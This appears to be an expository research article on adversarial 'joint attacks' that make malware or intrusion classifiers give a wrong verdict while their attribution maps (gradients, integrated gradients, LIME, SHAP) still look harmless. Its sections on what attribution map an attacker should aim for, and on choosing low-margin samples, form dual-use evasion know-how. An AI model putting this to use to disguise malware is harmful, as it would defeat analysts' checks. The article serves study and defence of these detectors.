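# Inputs that fool both a security classifier and its explanation

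## Why explanations are used to check a classifier's verdict

Many security tools use a machine-learning classifier to decide whether a file, an app or a stretch of network traffic is malicious. The classifier takes a list of numbers describing the input, called features, and returns a verdict such as "malicious" or "benign". Modern classifiers, especially neural networks, return no reasons with the verdict, so researchers pair them with an interpreter, a method that scores how much each feature counted towards a single verdict. These scores form an attribution map. For an image, the map is usually a heat map over the picture; for an app or a network connection, it is a ranked list of features.

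An analyst or an automatic rule can use the attribution map to decide whether to believe the classifier's verdict. An attacker must then defeat this explanation check as well as the classifier. In a joint attack, the attacker changes an input to produce both a wrong verdict and an attribution map that the attacker wants.

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, rebuilt a detector for malicious Android apps, a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Its features come from an app's manifest (hardware details and requested permissions) and code (network addresses and suspicious API calls, which are requests to sensitive functions of the phone). Suppose an app copies its user's text messages to a remote server, and its author has altered it so that such a detector now labels it benign. An analyst checks the attribution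 map before accepting the label. If the high scores are on features common in ordinary apps, the analyst closes the case. If they are on the permission to read messages, or on features with no plausible bearing on whether the app is malicious, the case stays open.

The idea of using an explanation to decide whether to trust a prediction goes back at least to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016), which introduced the interpreter LIME. In a security example from *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025), an analyst may want a sound explanation before taking down a flagged website, and an attacker who controls the explanation could lead the analyst to treat a malicious site as harmless. Supporting such decisions is the most common use of explanations in the security literature. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 74 studies and put over 48% of them in this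 category, though only 14% had tested their explanations on users.

### Evasion, in numbers and in working software

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The attacker starts from an input $x$ and looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than some limit $\varepsilon$, such that the classifier assigns $x+\delta$ to the class the attacker prefers. An attacker with white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model, can compute the gradient of the classifier's error, which gives the direction in which to change each feature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the result back within the limit if it has gone outside. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, and so must search by repeated queries or develop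 the attack on a substitute model.

These methods operate in feature space, the space of the numbers that a classifier takes as input. An attacker needs a working malicious app, which belongs to problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the link between the two as a feature mapping, a function from real objects to feature vectors. For software, this function typically has no inverse and no gradient, so an attacker may know exactly which vector would evade the classifier and still not know how to build an app that produces it. This is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Edits to the real app also tend to change features that the attacker did not mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

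Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on an attack in problem space. The attacker can make only certain edits; in software, for example, it may be possible to add some features, such as API calls, but not remove them. The edited object must also keep the behaviour that matters, look genuine to a person who inspects it, and survive ordinary preprocessing, such as the deletion of code that never runs. Working with 170,000 Android apps, they met all four constraints and evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app. A malware attack that must also fool the explanation has a fifth constraint, on the attribution map, which the other four don't cover.

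### Why an odd map is a warning

Analysts check a classifier's verdict against its explanation because they expect a wrong verdict to have unusual reasons, which the explanation will show. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, base their argument for this on the kinds of features an image classifier learns. Robust features, such as the wheels of a car, predict the class and are hard to change. Non-robust features are faint patterns that people do not notice. They predict the class just as well, but tiny alterations to the image can change them. A small perturbation can change only the non-robust features, so the verdict on an attacked image should depend on them more than usual.

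They built a detector on this hypothesis. For each image, they ran SHAP, an interpreter described below, on the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer to get a score for every pair of neuron and class. With 64 neurons and ten classes, each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has a "signature" of 640 numbers. They then trained a second neural network to distinguish the signatures of normal images from those of attacked ones. In one of their illustrations, an attack has made the classifier label a car as a cat. The image's signature keeps two of the five distinctive rows that normal cars share and gains part of a pattern typical of cats.

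The detector reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The scores stayed about the same (0.965 and 0.973) when Fidel and colleagues tested the detector on an attack method they had left out of training, so it had learned something more general than the traits of particular attacks.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to network traffic, using data from a testbed of 105 internet-connected devices. Here the scores belong to the input features themselves, 39 per traffic record. Sharma and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on the SHAP scores of unaltered malicious traffic. The system flags an input if the autoencoder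 rebuilds its scores badly. It wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered inputs. Of 10,000 attacked inputs, it missed 52 under FGSM, none under PGD and 96 under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the verdict.

The maps had moved a long way. The feature for the time between packets ranked 33rd in importance on clean traffic, 2nd under FGSM and 4th under PGD. (The published scores for DeepFool match those for FGSM to the last digit on every feature. Two different attacks would hardly do that, and I would guess a copying slip, so the DeepFool rankings deserve no weight.)

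These numbers are strong, but every attack behind them targeted only the classifier. Fidel and colleagues leave for future work attacks that adapt to their detector, which they say are not trivial to build because the SHAP calculation is not differentiable. An analyst may also be right to suspect an input with an odd map, yet be misled by the map about what the attacker changed. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, found that the attack had altered LIME's top-ranked feature in only 6.4% of cases, and at least one of its top three in 20%. A version of LIME that respects the rules of network protocols raised these figures to 15.2% and 38.4%.

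A classifier can give a wrong verdict while its explanation map still looks normal. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first systematic joint attack, which targets both the verdict and the map. Its example images show that an ordinary attack visibly changes the map, while a joint attack leaves it closely resembling the original. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) measured this difference while testing the premise that "stable, plausible explanations imply a stable, trustworthy decision". On one dataset, PGD, which targets only the verdict, forced the chosen verdict in 84.6% of attempts, but the resulting maps agreed poorly with the original rationale (0.258 on a scale where 1 is perfect). An attack that also targeted the map succeeded in 84.8% of attempts, with an agreement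 of 0.845.

### The interpreters

How hard it is to control a map depends on how the interpreter computes it. Below, $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for the class in question, $x_i$ is feature $i$, and $a_i$ is the score the interpreter gives that feature.

Gradient saliency is the simplest:

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Gradient saliency measures how fast the classifier's score would change if feature $i$ moved slightly. But a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$, gradient saliency gives the feature a score of zero, even though the feature is responsible for the whole output.

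Their remedy is integrated gradients. It compares the input with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, one half, by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The user chooses the baseline, which for images is often a black picture. For the Android detector, a vector of zeros would describe an app that requests nothing and calls nothing.

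Class activation maps apply to image networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces a number of channels, each a coarse grid showing where in the picture some pattern occurs, and a final linear layer weighs the channels for each class. The map adds up the channels with the weights of class $c$:

$$a[u,v] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, h_k[u,v]$$

Here $h_k[u,v]$ is the strength of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$. A position scores highly if it contains patterns that increase the network's output for the class.

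Learned masks ask what one would have to destroy to lose the verdict. The method called MASK solves a small optimisation problem for each input:

$$\min_{0\le m\le 1}\; f\big(b(x;m)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$$

The function $b$ blends the input with noise, keeping a feature where $m_i=1$ and replacing it with noise where $m_i=0$. (Zhang and colleagues describe the reverse coding in their text, but only this reading fits their penalty term.) The first term lowers the class score and the penalty limits how much of the input is replaced, so the replaced features are those the verdict most depended on. A related method, RTS, trains a separate network to produce the mask. After training, the network does this in one pass, without querying the classifier.

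LIME fits a simple model around one input. It makes many perturbed copies $z$ of the input, for example by setting random features to zero, asks the classifier to score each, and fits a linear function $g$ to the answers:

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores. LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so it is convenient for auditing a product from outside. But the copies may describe things that cannot exist. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of features that should be zero outside the TCP protocol. The explanation then depends on how the classifier behaves on traffic it will never receive.

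SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and the classifier's output as the payout:

$$a_i = \sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracketed term is the change in that output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over every order in which the features could be added. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ groups, so in practice SHAP estimates the sum. One version uses sampling and regression, much as LIME does, and another, which both detectors above use, relies on the structure of the neural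 network.

### Completeness, and how much it leaves open

Integrated gradients satisfies a property called completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

SHAP has the same property, called local accuracy, with the average output in place of $f(x')$. Gradient saliency lacks it, and LIME generally does too, because its fitted line need not pass through the point it explains. Lundberg and Lee show that one choice of weights gives LIME this property, and that the resulting fit yields the Shapley values. The entries of a class activation map add up approximately to the raw score of the class, a related property without an explicit baseline.

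Completeness is a limited safeguard. It requires an interpreter to account for the whole output but doesn't determine how the credit is divided among the features, so two complete methods can disagree without either being mistaken. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two such methods on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,3)$. On the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it the entire 1. The Shapley method averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. The minimum stays at 0 until the second feature is added, so that feature gets all the credit in each order, and each feature averages one half.

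The same freedom matters in an attack. Suppose a detector has a single score for maliciousness and an evasion lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1. If the map is complete and its baseline is fixed, its attributions must fall by 0.8 in total, but completeness does not determine which features account for the drop.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, because each defines importance through choices such as the baseline, the path or the way of perturbing. In one comparison they cite, covering six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Agreement can be even lower on security data. For one neural network on a standard intrusion dataset, El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.137 between LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings.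 An explanation can therefore be odd only relative to a particular interpreter, and an analyst has to know what that interpreter's maps normally look like.

### What the attacker wants from the verdict and the map

*SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger), a systematisation of attacks on explanations, sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters, preserves or ignores each of two outputs, the verdict and the explanation. Four combinations matter. The last column adds whether each counts as a joint attack in the sense used here.

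| Attack | Verdict | Attribution map | Joint attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | alter | ignore | no |
| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve | yes |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter | no |
| Dual | alter | alter | yes |

An attack that preserves both the prediction and the explanation achieves nothing, so that combination is omitted. Prediction-only attacks are the ordinary evasions that Fidel and Sharma's detectors caught. A prediction-preserving attack keeps the verdict "malicious" but corrupts its explanation. This can still help a criminal, because Mia and Pritom's concern about misled analysts also applies to true alarms, which an analyst may dismiss if the explanation looks like nonsense.

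Papers use "dual" for different kinds of attack. In Noppel and Wressnegger's table, a dual attack changes both the verdict and the explanation. This is narrower than "joint attack", which also covers attacks that leave the explanation unchanged. Zhang and colleagues apply "dual" to images whose explanation maps stay close to the original, and the "dual-target" attack on time series also preserves the explanation. Mia and Pritom use "I-attack" for an attack that changes only the explanation and "CI-attack" for one that changes both the verdict and the explanation.

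### What counts as a benign-looking map

An attacker who wants the map to "look benign" could mean at least three things by it.

One option for an attacker is to keep the original explanation map, which suits images. When a classifier diagnoses a skin lesion, a sensible map highlights the lesion whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. If the attacker flips the diagnosis and the map stays on the lesion, the map gives the doctor no reason to object.

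For malware, keeping the original map can give the attacker away. That map explained the verdict "malicious", so if the detector was good, it highlighted the permission to read messages and the call that sends them out. If the same map appears under the verdict "benign", the analyst sees the app's most suspicious features presented as reasons to call it harmless. How obvious the contradiction is depends on the display. Warnecke and colleagues use different colours for features that count for and against the verdict, which would expose it. Gradient saliency drops the sign, so the analyst sees only that the messaging permission mattered, though even that should prompt a second look.

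The attacker may therefore prefer to copy the explanation map of a typical benign sample. Noppel and Wressnegger call an attack targeted when it aims at one fixed map. They note that a map taken from a real, ordinary input is sure to be plausible, whereas an invented one, such as zero for every feature, may be impossible to reach. In their terms, this is a dual attack because it changes both the classifier's verdict and its explanation.

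A less ambitious aim is to move high scores from the incriminating features to a harmless one and leave the rest of the explanation map unchanged. The published precedent comes from images. If an attacker can alter only a small patch of a picture, that patch dominates the map, so the attack penalises high scores there. Noppel and Wressnegger class such attacks as semi-targeted because the desired map depends on the input. Changing only the top-scoring features may be enough to fool a human reader. Warnecke and colleagues stress that a security practitioner cannot work through a large set of features at once, and so needs explanations in which only a few score highly.

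The problem space restricts all of these aims. If the attacker cannot remove the call that sends messages, the call remains among the features, and the attack has to lower the call's score without removing it. Adding harmless code may help change the verdict, but each addition can introduce side-effect features that appear in the explanation map.

The right choice also depends on who is checking. The autoencoder of Sharma and colleagues learned what the maps of unaltered malicious traffic look like. An attack that preserved such a map exactly would probably pass, since it matches what the autoencoder learned, but a copied benign map might well set off the alarm. A human analyst who saw the verdict "benign" next to each map would probably accept the benign map and question the malicious one.

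## Mathematical results: when a verdict can change and its explanation need not

Whether an attacker can get a harmless-looking map depends on how the classifier computes its score and how the interpreter divides it up. A detector with three features is small enough to work through by hand. Let $a$ and $b$ be malicious features of an app, say the permission to read messages and the call that sends them out, and let $c$ be a harmless feature that the attacker can add. Each equals 1 if the app has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The detector's score is

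$$f(a,b,c) = -1 + (2a + 1.5b)(1-c)$$

and the verdict is "malicious" if the score is above 0. An app with both malicious features and without $c$, written $(1,1,0)$, scores $-1 + 3.5 = 2.5$. Adding $c$ gives $(1,1,1)$, which scores $-1$, so the verdict becomes "benign". The attacker has removed nothing, and the app still steals messages.

Once the added feature is present, the malicious features no longer affect the verdict. Nobody would design a detector this way, but a neural network could learn a milder version of this rule if $c$ was common in benign training apps and rare in malicious ones.

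### Two explanations of one verdict

The gradient of the score, with its signs kept, is

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a},\frac{\partial f}{\partial b},\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right) = \big(2(1-c),\; 1.5(1-c),\; -(2a+1.5b)\big)$$

The gradient is $(2, 1.5, -3.5)$ at $(1,1,0)$ and $(0, 0, -3.5)$ at $(1,1,1)$, so the malicious features $a$ and $b$ disappear from the map at the second point. The gradient is correct, because a small change to $a$ or $b$ there has no effect on the score. But an analyst who reads the map as a list of what matters in the app will see only $c$.

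Integrated gradients gives a different result. The line from the baseline $(0,0,0)$ to the attacked app passes through the points $(t,t,t)$. The score for $a$ is the integral of $2(1-t)$ from 0 to 1, which is 1. The same calculation gives 0.75 for $b$ and $-1.75$ for $c$. The three scores add up to 0, as completeness requires, because the detector scores both the baseline and the attacked app at $-1$.

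Shapley values from the same baseline are identical. Feature $a$ adds 2 if it enters before $c$ and nothing if it enters after. It enters before $c$ in half of the possible orders, so its average contribution is 1. The two methods agree here because this score is a sum of products of features, and both methods split a product evenly among its factors.

| Interpreter | Map of $(1,1,0)$, "malicious" | Map of $(1,1,1)$, "benign" |
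|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with signs | (2, 1.5, −3.5) | (0, 0, −3.5) |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, zero baseline | (2, 1.5, 0) | (1, 0.75, −1.75) |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | (2, 1.5, 0) | (1, 0.75, −1.75) |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | (2, 1.5, 0) | (0, 0, −3.5) |

LIME can give either answer, depending on its kernel, the rule that gives less weight to copies further from the original. Suppose LIME makes its copies by setting features to zero, uses all eight combinations, and multiplies a copy's weight by $w$ for each feature removed, with $w$ between 0 and 1. Without a penalty term, the fitted coefficients at $(1,1,1)$ are

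$$\left(\frac{2w}{1+w},\; \frac{1.5w}{1+w},\; \frac{-3.5}{1+w}\right)$$

The coefficient of $a$ is twice the weighted share of copies that lack $c$, because $a$ has an effect only in those copies. With equal weights ($w=1$), that share is one half, and LIME matches the Shapley values. As $w$ approaches 0, almost all the weight falls on copies that still have $c$, and LIME approaches the gradient.

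The theory of LIME supports both ends. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that equal weights yield the Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values and average a feature's contribution equally over all groups of other features. At the narrow end, only the effect of removing one feature at a time remains. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) finds that the coefficients of LIME for tabular data roughly follow the partial derivatives, and that a feature's coefficient is zero when its derivative is zero.

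The narrow-kernel limit is simpler in the toy example than in real software. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), every coefficient in tabular LIME vanishes when the kernel is very narrow, and at intermediate widths a coefficient can change sign as the width varies. The paper recommends wide kernels, which also keep the malicious features in the explanation in the toy example.

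The map also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the all-zero vector, the population mean and samples from the training data as common choices. Suppose the reference apps never have $a$ or $b$, and a share $q$ of them have $c$. Integrated gradients with their mean as the baseline gives $(1-q)$ times the earlier map. If nine in ten reference apps have $c$, the scores shrink to $(0.1, 0.075, -0.175)$. Their order stays the same, but in a detector with hundreds of other features they could easily fall below the part of the list that an analyst reads. If all the reference apps have $c$, the map is zero everywhere.

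### Without interactions the evidence stays

Now take a detector that simply adds up its evidence:

$$g = -1 + 2a + 1.5b - c - d - e$$

An app with only $a$ and $b$ again scores 2.5. The attacker adds the harmless features $c$, $d$ and $e$, which lowers the score to $-0.5$ and flips the verdict to "benign". But $a$ and $b$ keep their scores of 2 and 1.5, whether the interpreter uses gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values or LIME without a penalty term. A feature's effect on an additive score doesn't depend on which other features are present, so all four methods give the same scores.

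The attacker can only try to push the malicious features $a$ and $b$ down the list. Pushing both out of a top-five list ordered by size takes five additions that each weigh more than 2. A hundred weak additions would also flip the verdict, but they would leave $a$ and $b$ at the top of the list.

The gradient map is $(2, 1.5, -1, -1, -1)$ at every input, so the attack preserves the explanation exactly, with no extra effort from the attacker. For malware, though, a preserved map can reveal the attack.

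To remove the malicious features from the explanation map, an attacker therefore needs interactions, meaning added features that change how the classifier treats the existing ones. Linear detectors have no interactions and neural networks have many, but the algebra doesn't determine how many a given malware detector has or whether working code can trigger them.

### How far must the map move?

Zhang and colleagues give a lower limit for integrated gradients. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class that the attacker wants, $x$ the original input and $x^*$ the attacked one. They measure the change in the map by explaining $x^*$ with $x$ itself as the baseline:

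$$\Delta_i = (x^*_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x + t(x^*-x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Their Proposition 1 states that the change in the prediction is at most the L1 size of this map, which is the sum of its entries with their signs removed:

$$f(x^*) - f(x) \;\le\; \sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

For the proof, follow the classifier's output along the straight line from $x$ to $x^*$. By the chain rule, its rate of change at any point is the sum over features of $(x^*_i - x_i)$ times the partial derivative there. Integrating from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives the total change on one side and $\sum_i \Delta_i$ on the other, so

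$$f(x^*) - f(x) = \sum_i \Delta_i \le \sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

because no number is larger than its absolute value. The same argument covers a falling score.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a fundamental conflict between the attacker's two aims, because a confident wrong verdict needs a large change in the map. They add that attacks can still be effective, since the change in the map that would go unnoticed may be far larger than the change in prediction that the attack needs. The result has other limits that matter for security work.

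An analyst cannot compute $\Delta$, because that requires the original input and malware arrives already altered. $\Delta$ also gives zero to every feature the attacker left alone, because the factor $x^*_i - x_i$ is zero there. In the three-feature example, $\Delta$ is $(0, 0, -3.5)$, while $a$ and $b$ lose half of their scores in the maps computed from a zero baseline.

In theory, this gap can be closed by explaining both inputs from one fixed baseline, which gives the maps $m(x)$ and $m(x^*)$. By completeness, their totals differ by exactly $f(x^*) - f(x)$, so the L1 distance between the maps is at least $|f(x^*) - f(x)|$. In the example, the L1 distance between the maps $(2, 1.5, 0)$ and $(1, 0.75, -1.75)$ is $1 + 0.75 + 1.75 = 3.5$, which equals the drop in the score.

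The argument depends on completeness. Zhang and colleagues extend their discussion to other gradient-based interpreters, including gradient saliency, but the additive detector is a counterexample because its score falls by 3 while its gradient map does not change.

The limit also applies to a total, which can be spread over many inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested images of 224 by 224 pixels and divided the L1 distance between two maps by the number of pixels, 50,176. If an attack raises a probability by 0.9, the guaranteed change averages 0.000018 per pixel, which no one would see on a heat map. They report average distances of 0.01 to 0.09 for their own joint attacks, though on other interpreters and map scales. In a table of network traffic with 20 columns, the same 0.9 averages 0.045 per column, and an attacker has far fewer columns to spread it over.

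Security data often resembles the table even when the feature list is long. An Android detector may check for many thousands of features, but with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to every feature the app lacks. Any change in the detector's score between two apps must therefore be attributed to features present in at least one of them.

The limit depends on how much the score changes, not on whether the verdict changes. An attacker who lowers the probability of "malicious" from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but the maps need to differ by only 0.1 in total.

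### Comparing maps for two classes

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* that joint attacks look easy because researchers measure the change in the map poorly. An interpreter can explain the score of any class, including one the classifier did not choose. In one of their examples, an attack makes the classifier label a picture of a monkey as "fish". The attack weakens the map for "monkey" and strengthens the map for "fish", but an attacker who only has to keep one of these maps steady can let the other change.

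They therefore compare both. Write $I(x,y)$ for the map that explains the score of class $y$ on input $x$. With $y$ as the original class and $y'$ as the attacker's target, the measure is

$$D = \tfrac12\Big(\lVert I(x,y)-I(x^*,y)\rVert_1 + \lVert I(x,y')-I(x^*,y')\rVert_1\Big)$$

If the interpreter is complete, every successful attack satisfies

$$D \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

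Here $f_y$ is the raw score for class $y$, before the network turns scores into probabilities. The right-hand side is half the classifier's margin on the original input, so it doesn't depend on how much the attacker changes that input.

The proof uses the completeness step twice. The target's score rises by at most the L1 change in the target's map, and the original class's score falls by at most the L1 change in its own map. Adding the two inequalities gives

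$$\big[f_{y'}(x^*) - f_y(x^*)\big] + \big[f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big] \le 2D$$

Because the attack succeeded, the target class now scores at least as high as the original class, so the first bracket is nonnegative. Dropping that bracket gives the bound.

Measuring the map for only one class is not enough. Suppose the network gives "monkey" a score of 5 and "fish" a score of 1. An attack that raises "fish" to 5.1 and leaves "monkey" at 5 flips the verdict. Completeness doesn't require the map for "monkey" to change, but the map for "fish" must change by at least 4.1 in total. If the measure includes both maps, $D$ cannot fall below 2, however the attacker flips the verdict.

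The choice of L1 distance also matters. The more common Euclidean distance squares the entries before adding them, so an attacker can make it smaller by spreading a change over many pixels. Over 50,176 pixels, the change in score guarantees a minimum Euclidean distance 224 times smaller than the minimum L1 distance.

### What the experiments found

Boopathy and colleagues tested how small an attacker could make $D$ by building a joint attack that minimises it while forcing the classifier to predict the target class. They increased the weight on $D$ until the attack could no longer flip the verdict, and recorded the discrepancy from the last successful attack. They repeated the test with measures that use only the original class or every class, and with Euclidean distance instead of L1.

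For the monkey image, rank correlation measures how closely the attacked map matches the original, and a value of 1 means that both maps rank the regions in the same order. All the figures are for class activation maps.

| Attack | Map for "monkey" | Map for "fish" |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, which ignores the maps | 0.478 | 0.504 |
| Joint attack on the original class's map only | 0.711 | 0.413 |
| Joint attack on both maps | 0.521 | 0.542 |

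When the attack targets only one map, it does well on that map but worse than PGD on the other. When it has to target both, it barely improves on PGD.

The averages over test images show the same pattern, but less strongly. For class activation maps on CIFAR-10, the discrepancy left after the attack, scaled by the range of the original map, was 2.50 when measured on both classes and 1.95 on the original class alone. Boopathy and colleagues also let the attacker change pixels by up to 60% more than the minimum that PGD needed. According to their slope figures, this changed the two-class discrepancy by about 3% and the one-class discrepancy by about 9%. With integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the two measures were nearly equal (4.98 and 4.95), so the second class matters much more for some interpreters than for others.

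They also compared the bound with what attacks achieve. On small networks, the median discrepancy was 9.82 against a median margin term of 8.11 for handwritten digits, and 4.36 against 3.54 for CIFAR-10. They present this as evidence that the bound is tight, and it is. A tight bound also means that an attacker can keep the discrepancy close to the minimum. For the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, the margin term was at most 0.52, so the bound forces little change in their maps. A malware author who can choose which sample to disguise would start with one the detector was already unsure about.

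These are all distances between maps. Boopathy and colleagues don't set an alarm threshold or count false alarms, so their experiments show that attacked maps differ from the originals, but not whether a person or a rule would detect them. They mainly use the measure as a penalty in training, which belongs with the tests of defences.

### What an analyst would have to compute

To use the bound directly, an analyst needs four maps, one for each of the two classes on both the original and the attacked input. The maps must come from a complete interpreter applied to raw scores, with signs and sizes intact. Many displays rescale every map to its own largest value, which destroys the totals the bound depends on.

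The original input is hard to obtain. A defender might have it if an attacker repackaged a known app or slightly altered a catalogued piece of malware. But a defender who can match the new file to catalogued malware already knows what it is and hardly needs the map.

An analyst who has only the attacked input learns nothing from completeness beyond the score. An evasive app that scores $-1$ has a map with the same total as any benign app that scores $-1$, so any sign of the attack in the map must be in how that total is divided among the features.

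The two-class measure also compares maps that a normal tool doesn't show side by side. A typical display explains the winning class, so an analyst would see $I(x,y)$ for the original and $I(x^*,y')$ for the attacked version. Suppose the attack changes the scores from 5 for "monkey" and 1 for "fish" to 1 and 5. Each class's map must change by at least 4, so $D$ is at least 4. But both displayed maps sum to 5, so completeness allows them to be identical. The attack in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* aims for this kind of result.

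Many security classifiers have only two classes. If the detector produces a single score for maliciousness, the map for "benign" is the map for "malicious" with its signs reversed. The second map then adds no information, and Boopathy and colleagues' bound adds nothing to the fixed-baseline version of Zhang and colleagues' result. The second map can help only if the network computes separate raw scores for the two classes, because an attacker could then raise the "benign" score without changing the "malicious" one. An analyst would know which other class to check, whereas Boopathy and colleagues have to guess the attacker's target during training, which they do by weighting every wrong class by its predicted probability.

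### Stable maps and the defender's dilemma

So far the question has been how little a map can move. Much of the theory on explanations asks the opposite, how to stop maps from jumping when the input barely changes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, answer this for interpreters that score features by removing them, such as those based on Shapley values. Let $L$ be the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its score can change per unit of distance. For $d$ features, if the interpreter fills in removed features from a baseline or from the overall data,

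$$\lVert m(x) - m(x^*)\rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\; L\; \lVert x - x^*\rVert_2$$

In the three-feature example, $L$ is about 4.3 for inputs between 0 and 1, and the attack moves the input by 1, so the ceiling is about 14.9. The Shapley map moves by 2.15. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too cautious because they assume the classifier's worst behaviour anywhere. The constant rises if the interpreter instead fills in removed features with values that fit the ones it kept. Lin and colleagues conclude that the robustness of an attribution depends largely on the robustness of the underlying model.

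An explanation map can be stable without being safe, as Noppel and Wressnegger show. They sort the requirements in the literature by which pairs of inputs must have similar maps (all pairs, nearby pairs, or pairs with the same verdict) and by how similar the maps must be. Some combinations are useless, such as requiring identical maps for all inputs. Others are easy to confuse because authors have used the term "attributional robustness" for different combinations.

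Which requirement a defender should choose depends on the attacker. If the attacker will corrupt the explanation map but leave the verdict alone, it is enough to require similar maps for nearby inputs with the same verdict. Noppel and Wressnegger note that it is reasonable to exempt pairs with different verdicts, since "Why is this a cat?" and "Why is this a dog?" should have different answers. Because of this exemption, the requirement does not cover an attacker who also changes the verdict. The defender can remove the exemption and require similar maps for all nearby inputs, but this helps an attacker who wants to change the verdict and preserve the explanation, because the system then guarantees that the disguised file's map will resemble the original's.

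Requiring the explanation map to change by some minimum amount whenever the verdict changes would rule out a preserved map, but it would also help a dual attacker who wants to make the map as different as possible.

| Requirement for nearby inputs | Attack it hinders | Attack it leaves open or helps |
|---|---|---|
| Similar maps if the verdict is the same | Prediction-preserving | Any attack that changes the verdict |
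| Similar maps whatever the verdict | Prediction-preserving and dual | Explanation-preserving |
| Clearly different maps if the verdict changes | Explanation-preserving | Dual, with any sufficiently different map |

The last row is the most worrying for malware. It requires the new map to be far from the original but allows any direction of change. An attacker who copies the map of a typical benign app will usually meet this requirement without extra effort, because that map is usually far from the original.

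Stability can conflict with usefulness even when there is no attacker. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) study explanations meant to show a person how to change a decision. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards an allowed change that would achieve the person's goal, wherever one exists. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution can be both recourse sensitive and continuous (free of sudden jumps).

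A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let $f(x) = x^2$, and suppose the person wants to raise the score by at least 1 and can move by at most 2. Below $-0.75$ only a move to the left works, so the attribution must be negative. Above $0.75$ only a move to the right works, so it must be positive. In between, either direction works and the attribution may have either sign, but it cannot be zero, because zero doesn't indicate a direction. A continuous attribution would have to pass through zero to go from negative to positive, so no continuous attribution can meet these requirements.

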